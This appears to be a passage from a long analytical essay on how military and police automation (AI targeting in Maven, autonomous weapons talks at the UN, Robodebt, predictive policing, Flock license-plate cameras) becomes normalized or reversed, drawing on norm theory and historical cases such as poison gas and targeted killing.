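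A more accurate system can also make more errors if it increases the number of strikes. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and one in 100 hits the wrong place, so ten go wrong. Better software halves the error rate but finds so many more targets that the army carries out 4,000 strikes, and 20 go wrong. Advocates can truthfully say that the system has become twice as accurate, even though twice as many strikes go wrong. Which outcome is better depends on what the additional strikes achieve, and the Iran war offers the advocates little support. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, the head of Central Command had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and ships. Feldstein attributes this to leaders confusing the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

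Saving time reduces mistakes only if someone uses that time for checking. In 2022 the Pentagon started a program to map where civilians were and analyze the risks to them before an attack. Drawing on interviews with more than a dozen current and former national security staff, Allam (2026) found in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025, lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Some of the harm that critics attribute to Maven may therefore come from these decisions. They also weaken the argument that faster software gives officers more time to protect civilians, because the department removed many of the people who would have used that time.

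### A supplier's objection

The most serious recent challenge to Maven came from Anthropic, whose model Claude became part of the system in late 2024 and helped users search documents and generate target lists. The company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military work.

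Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

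Google's employees objected to Maven while it was still a trial, which its own users had unplugged. By the time Anthropic objected, the military was using the system to fight a war. Anthropic asked for less than Google's employees had, and was willing to stay if the military accepted two limits. Neither objection stopped the program. By autumn the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Klare names OpenAI among the replacements, and Kraus counts Google among the companies willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

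The dispute suggests that entrenchment protects the platform more than the companies that supply its parts. Several firms sell language models that can do similar work, so the Pentagon could replace Claude within months. Replacing Palantir would be much harder, because its software holds the map, the data connections and the procedures of every regional command. Palantir has shown no wish for limits like Anthropic's, and its spokesperson told Shabibi that the technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians. The lawsuits concerned which companies may supply the Pentagon, so no judge had to decide whether it should use AI to choose targets.

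## How repeated use changes norms and law

No treaty settles whether armed forces may use AI to choose targets. Political scientists describe two ways a rule might come about. In one, campaigners argue for a rule and governments adopt it. In the other, armed forces act first, and the practices they repeat often enough become the standard by which others judge them.

### Persuasion or practice

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the first account in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, such as states, and describe a three-stage life cycle for norms.

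1. Emergence. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, present a practice as wrong and persuade a first group of governments.
2. Cascade. Once about a third of all states have joined, including the states without which the rule would achieve little, others follow quickly. Many do so to protect their reputation, without anyone having changed their minds.
3. Internalization. People take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

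Their best example is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. About 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has passed the same numerical threshold. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 130 countries in favor of a legally binding instrument, about two-thirds of all states. Only about a dozen oppose one, but they include the United States, Russia and Israel. The landmine treaty could work without the United States and Russia because most of the countries where mines were killing civilians could join. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the states that develop them would restrain very few weapons.

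Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss proposed the second account in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018). They argue that scholars focus too much on public debate and on fundamental norms, such as the duty to spare civilians. Armed forces also develop procedural norms, which are working standards for doing a task properly. Engineers decide what an operator will see, officers write a drill around the display, and crews practice the drill until it seems the obvious way to work. By the time diplomats meet to discuss the operator's role, this practice has already set a standard for it.

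In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, years of fruitless talks mean that no norm has formed, but Bode and Huelss's account allows that one may be forming during those years in places where campaigners are not represented.

### What air defense did to the operator

Bode and Tom Watts looked for such a norm in air defense, where automation has a long history. Their *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) examines 28 systems from around the world, along with several disasters. Militaries automated these systems because a missile flying just above the sea may leave a ship's crew only seconds to respond. The US Navy has mounted the Phalanx gun on its ships since 1980. In automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires at an incoming object by itself, while the operator supervises and can stop it if necessary.

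With each new function, operators did less aiming and more monitoring. Bode and Watts argue that supervisors have real control only if they understand how the system classifies objects, know their surroundings well and have enough time to question its output, but crews often lack all three.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy jet. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The procedure suited a mass missile attack, but during the main fighting there were only nine missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by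 friendly aircraft.

The board recommended giving operators a larger role. John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising an automated system takes more expertise than the Army's training gave its crews.

The operator's smaller role also came to look sufficient. Bode found in a 2023 article that delegates to the UN talks on autonomous weapons either left out air defense or mentioned it with approval. Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012 and requires senior officials to review most new ones. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attack. The armed forces already owned such systems, so the exemption accommodated existing practice.

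Automation doesn't explain every disaster. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending to attack. Heller could cite the case as an example of human judgment failing under stress.

Bode and Watts give stronger evidence that the operator's role shrank than that a general norm emerged. Someone may think a minute's supervision is enough for shooting down missiles and still reject it for killing people. The American exemption reflects the same distinction, since it covers only attacks on objects.

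### Targeted killing becomes a procedure

The United States' killing of suspected terrorists away from battlefields over a quarter of a century illustrates both accounts. In July 2001, the American ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, said his government did not support Israel's "extrajudicial killings" of Palestinian suspects. Within a week of the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush had secretly authorized the CIA to kill members of al-Qaeda. In November 2002, a drone strike in Yemen killed six people in a car, one of them an American citizen. Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, called it a summary execution.

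The exception grew quickly, from 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Bush to 563 under Barack Obama, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count. In May 2012, Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times reported that more than 100 national security staff met by secure video to go through suspects' biographies and nominate targets. The nominations went to the White House, where Obama approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia and the riskiest ones in Pakistan. The government also counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent.

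That October, Greg Miller of the Washington Post reported that officials were building a single database, the "disposition matrix", which set out how to deal with each suspect. The officials expected the killing to continue for at least another decade. Shane then reported that the White House had hurried to write down its rules before the November election, in case Obama lost and a successor inherited the program without any.

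Obama approved the rules in May 2013 as the Presidential Policy Guidance. They applied outside "areas of active hostilities", and later presidents rewrote them.

| Year | Who approved strikes | Who could be a target | Protection of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Senior officials from several agencies, with the president deciding disputes | People who posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and whom no one could feasibly capture | "Near certainty" that no civilian would be hurt |
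| 2017 | Commanders, under plans for each country | Ordinary members of armed groups as well | Near certainty for women and children, but a lower standard for adult men in some countries |
| 2022 | The president, for each name added to the list | People who posed a continuing, imminent threat | Near certainty |
| 2025 | Commanders | A wider range of people | No public standard |

The rules probably limited the killing under presidents who wanted restraint, but it is hard to say by how much. By the Bureau's count, strikes in Pakistan fell from 128 in 2010 to 50 in 2012 and 27 in 2013, so most of the fall came before the guidance. The CIA's campaign there was also exempt from part of the guidance. Even a careful standard could fail. In January 2015, a strike near the Afghan border killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, whom hundreds of hours of surveillance had not detected.

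The rules were also easy to undo because they were presidential policy, and a new president could replace them by signing new ones. Strike figures from Somalia suggest that the killing closely followed such changes. Joe Biden's 2022 rules exempted strikes in defense of partner forces, which included many of the strikes in Somalia.

Presidents tightened the limits twice, although Higgs's ratchet theory would lead one to expect them only to loosen. The practice survived every revision. Each administration inherited a staff, a list, a set of legal opinions and terms such as "near certainty" that it could adjust, so the debate in Washington was mostly about how strict the rules should be. A written procedure made the killing easier to limit and harder to abolish, because officials could answer objections to the practice by improving the procedure. No one can know whether a president without such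 rules would have killed more people or given up the practice.

The range of targets also grew. In January 2020, an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general. In September 2025, American forces began bombing boats in the Caribbean that officials said were carrying drugs. The strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of the year. The Coast Guard had long stopped such boats and arrested their crews. The administration said the people killed were combatants in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The 2001 law authorizing force against those responsible for September 11 did not cover them.

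Andris Banka and Adam Quinn argue in *Killing Norms Softly* (2018) that a half-secret program of drone strikes weakened the American norm against assassination. Officials let the public learn about the strikes gradually, through leaks and unofficial briefings, and defended them openly only once they were familiar. Polls fit this account in the United States but not in most other countries. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists. In Pew's 2014 survey, more people opposed the strikes than supported them in 39 of 44 countries.

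### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block one. In 2023, the parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the group agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines the weapons.

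The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the group adopted the final version, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depended on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. So a manufacturer can't exempt a weapon by saying its main job is something else. A weapon that attacks only a particular enemy formation picked out by officers may fall outside the definition, but one that selects its own targets from a class of objects falls inside it. The definition may therefore cover some of the air-defense systems that delegates had been content to ignore.

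There is much less agreement on human control. In 2025 the phrase under debate was "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later the phrase was "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the paragraph's earlier wording but could accept the new phrase because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

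IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a meeting the following week, where Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control as a critical advance.

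Governments and officials could welcome or criticize the same text because they mean different things by control.

| Who | What they consider adequate |
|---|---|
| Russia | Human control matters, but each state decides what form it takes |
| United States | Control and human judgment are necessary to comply with the law of war, and experts should work out the details |
| Turkey | The text sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control |
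| Italy | People may exercise control directly or indirectly |
| Austria | Humans must always remain in control, and a treaty should say so |
| Volker Türk, UN human rights chief | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on systems that people cannot understand, predict or control |

The officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on a name might satisfy Italy's version, and would probably satisfy Russia's, since Russia would leave the method to the army.

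The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating new rules, first as a binding protocol, then as an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. the text on the screen still included the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press also reported that the states had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. In the AP story, published by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the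 UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because diplomats must now work on an instrument and not just on elements of one. But the consensus rule and two-year timetable leave armed forces free to develop their own standards while diplomats negotiate. In September the American delegate suggested that states exchange information about their practice, which would "directly inform the elaboration of an instrument". This is sensible, because a rule written without knowing how the weapons work would probably fail. The exchange would also let states that have the weapons shape the rule by using them, much as Bode and Huelss expect.

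### American policy on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive's defenders see this as an advantage, because a ship under missile attack and a drone searching a town call for different kinds of judgment. But the lack of a clear definition also makes it hard for an outsider to show that anyone has broken the rule.

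The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fill the gap in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defense bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which would give the Pentagon the kind of evidence NASA had about its O-rings. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

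The executive branch was taking a different approach. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of the Washington Post's report, 谭 (2026) writes that President Trump issued an order in June to update the directive within 90 days. The government had published no new version by late September. Several provisions of the existing directive resemble the clauses that were dropped from the UN text.

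On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the Pentagon meets them, it may have a headquarters for autonomous warfare before it has settled how to define the judgment that people must exercise there. The British government is also writing its law on police facial recognition after the practice has spread.

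### Why poison gas did not become normal

Repeated use is not enough to make a practice acceptable. Poison gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured around a million more. Italy later used it in Ethiopia, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen, Iraq against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, and Syria against rebel-held towns. Yet armies do not treat it as an ordinary weapon. The 1993 convention that bans chemical weapons has 193 member states, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile.

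In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argues that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited military value explains the ban, since armies have kept other weapons that are cruel or unreliable. At The Hague in 1899, governments renounced shells designed to spread poisonous gas before any army had used them in war. So when Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, people already had a rule to judge it by. Later governments could describe each new use as a violation and respond with stricter law. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American strikes. It kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended its voting rights.

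In international law, a practice creates a customary rule only when states follow it in the belief that the law requires or allows it. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception, it confirms the rule. By denying its attacks altogether, Syria also conceded that they would have been wrong.

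The court's test misses changes in what a rule's words mean, because a government can still follow the rule as written. American officials defending targeted killing, for example, didn't claim a right to assassinate. They said the strikes were self-defense against an imminent threat, which the law permits, so their defense seems to pass the test. But in a paper that leaked in 2013, the Justice Department said that an imminent threat did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Under that reading, "imminent" covered many more people.

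A clear rule of submarine warfare weakened when major naval powers broke it. A 1930 treaty, whose rules the main naval powers reaffirmed in 1936, required a submarine to move everyone on a merchant ship to a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted. Surfacing to do this made the submarine an easy target. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning. At Nuremberg, the judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rule, but they did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because the American navy had done the same in the Pacific.

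| Practice | Rule before wide use | How users defended it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Categorical | Mostly by denying it | The rule grew stricter |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | Clear, but costly to obey | As retaliation or necessity | The rule lost most of its force |
| Targeted killing | A ban with an exception for self-defense | Openly, by widening the exception | The practice lasted, and many countries still reject it |
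| Automated air defense | None on the operator's role | Openly, as a technical need | Few people object |

Four cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that a norm's survival depends most on whether outsiders can recognize a breach and whether powerful states want to commit one. Outsiders can tell that an army has used sarin, but nobody outside the government can tell whether an officer had "near certainty" before a strike. Military value also matters more than Price allows. Gas is much less effective against troops with masks, and in the Second World War each side feared retaliation in kind, so the taboo never had to stop armies on its own from using a weapon that every major army badly wanted.

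Autonomous weapons are more like submarines than gas in their military value, and "control and human judgment" is closer to "near certainty" than to a ban on sarin. Compliance with Türk's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to check, although investigators would still have to establish that a machine had chosen the victim. The ban would also match a distinction the American armed forces already make in air defense, where the exemption from senior review covers attacks on objects but not on people.

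## Cases where adoption stopped or was reversed

Armies used poison gas again and again without making it acceptable. Most of the other practices described so far survived, and studying only survivors cannot show why they survived. Suppose police try 100 surveillance tools in short trials, keep 20 and abandon 80. A researcher who studies only the 20 still in daily use will find that all of them began as trials, and may wrongly conclude that trials lead to acceptance. Having a trial cannot explain why police kept some tools and abandoned others, because all 100 had one.

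Studying only cases with the same outcome can be misleading, as the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars who had studied a few fast-growing economies, most of them in East Asia, had concluded that repressing labor helped countries grow. When Geddes looked at a much larger group of developing countries, the connection largely disappeared.

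The five practices below all stopped, at least for a time. They range from a week-old policy that nobody had used to a program that had run for years. The CIA's interrogations involved no software, and Australia's debt notices needed only simple arithmetic.

### The CIA's secret prisons

After September 11, 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers approved ten interrogation techniques for Abu Zubaydah, its first important prisoner. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning. The CIA held at least 119 people in all, according to a Senate press release reprinted by ENEWSPF (2014).

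The work soon became routine, with its own budget and a staff much like the professional cadre in Kelman's account of torture. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that contractors made up 85 percent of the program's workforce by 2008. A company run by two psychologists who had devised the techniques received $81 million. But the program never became an accepted practice, because it depended on being kept secret from the public.

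Secrecy also made the CIA's interrogation program fragile. RealClearWorld's *Findings from the U.S. Senate Report on CIA Interrogation Methods* (2014) lists the committee's conclusion that the program "had effectively ended by 2006", partly because of press leaks and reduced cooperation from other countries. The Washington Post had revealed the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005, and in September 2006 President Bush moved the 14 prisoners then in CIA custody to Guantánamo Bay.

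President George W. Bush continued the CIA's interrogation program. In July 2007 he authorized a narrower version, and in March 2008 he vetoed a bill that would have limited the agency to the techniques in the Army's interrogation manual (Congressional Research Service, *Interrogation of Detainees*, 2009).

President Obama imposed that limit on his third day in office, in *Executive Order 13491* (2009). He also told the CIA to close its prisons and barred interrogators from relying on the Justice Department's Bush-era opinions about interrogation. In those opinions, the department had told interrogators that the techniques were legal, which served as the program's authorization in Kelman's sense.

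A later president could have revoked the order with a signature, so the U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 114–92* (2015), made the Army manual binding for the interrogation of anyone the government holds in an armed conflict. The Army must keep the manual public, and its methods must not involve force or the threat of it. The law exempts the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other federal law enforcement agencies, although a Federalist Society commentary described it as covering all government agents.

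In January 2017 the press obtained *Detention and Interrogation of Enemy Combatants*, a draft order for President Trump that would have revoked Obama's order and started a review of whether to reopen the CIA program. The draft described the 2015 law as "a significant statutory barrier" to reopening it. Trump never signed the draft, but the law may not be the only reason, since his defense secretary also opposed torture. The law's limit was still in the U.S. Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Limitation on interrogation techniques*.

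The dispute over the program continued after it ended. Intelligence officials and Republican members of Congress insisted in 2014 that the interrogations had produced valuable information (Fortune, 2014). A criminal investigation ended in 2012 without charges. *CIA torture casts shadow over 9/11 prosecution 25 years later* (Deese and Brest, 2026) describes how the torture still complicates the trial of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the accused planner of the 9/11 attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA May Have Waterboarded More Detainees Than Previously Admitted* (2026), declassified FBI records describe an apparent waterboarding at a secret Afghan prison, which casts doubt on the CIA's claim that it used the technique on only three people.

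The journalist Mark Mazzetti argued in *The Way of the Knife* (2013) that the CIA partly replaced interrogation with killing because its officers came to fear prosecution over the prisons and saw drone strikes as safer. The number of strikes rose steeply from 2008, which fits his account, but better drones and looser rules for Pakistan could have caused the increase without any change in the prisons. The order and the statute govern only the treatment of people in custody, so neither restricted drone strikes.

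### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's welfare agency began comparing its records with tax data to find people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only a total for the year. The software averaged that total across fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

Consider a student who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her A$500 in all 26 fortnights. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, her supposed debt is

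13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600

She owed nothing. To prove it, she had to find payslips that might be several years old.

At its peak, the automated system that Australians called Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices of discrepancies a week. Before the change, staff had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The agency had removed the employee who might have asked whether a student had really worked all year.

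Lawyers inside the Australian government warned in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme started, that averaging income to calculate welfare debts did not fit the law. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with debts could not learn from them.

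Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019 with the help of a legal aid lawyer. The government reduced her debt to zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. An agency can keep an unlawful practice going for years by giving in to anyone determined enough to sue. Deanna Amato brought a second case that June. This time the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful on November 27, 2019. Officials had stopped relying on income averaging alone a week earlier.

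Robodebt had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and settled a class action, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejects the finding. Officials had expected the scheme to save billions of dollars, but the commission estimated that it cost the government A$565 million more than it recovered.

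The agency has not gone back to raising debts from averages alone, but related problems have persisted. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found that the agency had for years unlawfully spread people's pay across benefit periods when paydays and reporting dates didn't match. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to make those calculations valid retroactively. The same year, the Ombudsman found that an automated system for enforcing job-search rules had unlawfully ended the benefits of 964 people. The court case and the inquiry ended one method of calculation, but not the practice of letting software act before anyone had checked the law.

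### Predictive policing in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz

Researchers working with the Los Angeles police built PredPol on an idea from earthquake science. After a burglary, another one nearby is more likely for a while, like an aftershock. The software used records of past crimes to mark 500-by-500-foot squares on a map where officers should spend time during their next shift. Los Angeles and Santa Cruz began using it in 2011. Los Angeles also ran a program called LASER, which scored people instead of places. Someone could get five points for gang membership, five for being on parole and one for each recent encounter with the police. Those with the most points went on a list for special attention.

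PredPol's best evidence came from field trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, which George Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015. The software predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did, and patrols that followed its predictions reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in the company.

*To Predict and Serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, identified the main danger of predictive policing, which is that police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it occurs. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, it kept sending police to neighborhoods they already patrolled heavily, although surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. PredPol replied that it did not use drug arrests. Lum and Isaac's criticism matters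 less for burglary, which victims usually report.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, sued for records of these programs in 2018. The police department's inspector general then reviewed the programs and reported in March 2019 that officers had chosen people for the LASER list inconsistently. Nearly half of the people on it had one arrest for violent crime or none. He also could not establish whether PredPol had reduced crime. The department ended LASER the following month. It ended PredPol in April 2020, when the police chief said the pandemic had left no money for it, which allowed the department to stop without admitting that the critics were right. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a news digest on surveillance, credits the coalition with getting predictive policing out of Los Angeles.

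The police chief of Santa Cruz, Andy Mills, dropped the department's predictive policing software in 2017 because he thought it set officers against the people they served. In June 2020 the city became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing.

The methods stayed in use after the product was gone. In 2021 PredPol changed its name to Geolitica, and the Guardian reported that a new Los Angeles program for directing patrols with data had many of the old flaws. In 2023 the news site the Markup checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime the police had recorded. Geolitica closed at the end of that year. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and already sold its own software for planning patrols, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired some of its technology. In October 2026, the Los Angeles council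 was considering a trial of license-plate readers on streetlights.

### Armed police robots in San Francisco

San Francisco's police owned 17 remote-controlled robots, mostly for handling bombs. Under a 2021 California law, the department needed the elected Board of Supervisors to approve a written policy for them. One supervisor, Aaron Peskin, proposed a sentence forbidding the use of robots as force against any person. The police crossed it out and wrote that robots could use deadly force if lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. Only a few of the most senior officers could approve its use. Police in Dallas had already used a robot carrying explosives in 2016 to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers.

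On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. Protesters gathered at City Hall, the vote drew international news coverage, and one supervisor who had voted yes said publicly that he regretted it. City ordinances need two votes, so the supervisors voted again a week later. They temporarily banned police from using robots to kill and sent the clause that allowed it back to a committee.

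The practice had not become routine, and nobody had been trained for it. The police had no contract to cancel and no arrests to cite in the policy's defense. Because a second vote was mandatory, supervisors could change their minds without anyone proposing a repeal. The reversal was also narrow. The police kept their robots, though there is no public sign that they have asked for the deadly-force power again. In March 2024, the city's voters loosened the board's control over other police technology by passing Proposition E, which allowed the police to use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before the board approved a policy for it.

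In New York, a reversal lasted only two years. The city's police leased a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which they called Digidog, and ended the lease early in April 2021 after residents objected to seeing it at a public housing building. In 2023 a new mayor, Eric Adams, bought two of the robots for $750,000, and they returned under the same name. Adams said that the city had stepped back because a few loud people opposed the robot, and that he did not operate that way. Officials had ended the lease under pressure, not because a law required it, so a mayor who did not mind the pressure could bring the robots back.

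### License-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, rents cameras that photograph the back of every passing car. Software reads the plate and checks it against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Police can also search the stored records to see where a car has been, and agencies can share their records with one another. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by February 2026 the company had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. In many towns the cameras had become accepted practice, paid for from the regular police budget and rarely discussed.

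Data sharing opened local Flock cameras to agencies across the country. In 2025 an Illinois state audit found that Flock had given federal border officers access to cameras in the state through a pilot program that broke state law, according to Fortune (2026). In Oxnard, California, an audit found that agencies outside the state could search the city's data without its knowledge, despite its security settings. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that police in Mountain View, California, found a similar problem and that the council voted unanimously to end the contract. By then federal agents were arresting large numbers of immigrants, and residents feared that their town's cameras were contributing to the arrests.

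Other cities acted after errors or abuse. The Los Angeles police said in July 2026 that they would not renew their contract with Flock, after an audit found that officers had investigated 161 car owners within two months because the system wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted a police officer on 100 felony charges for misusing the system. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) describes both cases. In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to end its contract around the time it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

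The number of places ending or rejecting contracts for Flock's license plate readers rose quickly. *Procurement Power* (2025), from the digital rights group EFF, counted at least 23 that ended, canceled or rejected contracts between February and December 2025. The campaign group Secure Justice counted 90 in August 2026 alone and 214 since 2021, TechSpot reported, though its *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions. The larger total equals about 4 percent of the number of agencies with contracts. Opposition crossed party lines. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked the cameras as an invasion of privacy, and days later the state barred every make of plate reader from its highways.

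Plymouth, Minnesota, found it harder to remove its Flock cameras than to vote against them. Police there had stopped the journalist Joel Feder and his wife after the cameras wrongly tracked them for days over supposedly stolen plates. The council voted "overwhelmingly" to stop using the cameras, Kelley (2026) reports in *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*. The police closed their accounts the next morning and wrote to Flock. After more than a week without a reply from the company's headquarters, the police chief had his staff unplug the cameras. The city could not simply take them down, because Flock owns them. A month after the vote, the chief still had no date for their removal, Feder (2026) writes in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*.

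Other places had similar trouble:

- Evanston, Illinois, switched off its 19 cameras in August 2025, according to the City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025). It then covered them with trash bags while it waited for the company to collect them. Dayton, Ohio, later did the same, 404 Media reported.
- Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed 16 cameras in October 2025. A month later Flock's technicians put up two more, because nobody had canceled an old work order. Until then the city had only deactivated its account. It now ended the contract, according to the City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025).
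- Police in Grass Valley, California, found that the company had reinstalled many cameras within weeks of their removal, according to TechRadar.

A company can also keep data after a city stops using its cameras. An analysis for Berkeley, California, found that the contract gave Flock a perpetual license to keep anonymized data derived from the city's records and let the company transfer the contract to a buyer without the city's consent (City of Berkeley (2026)).

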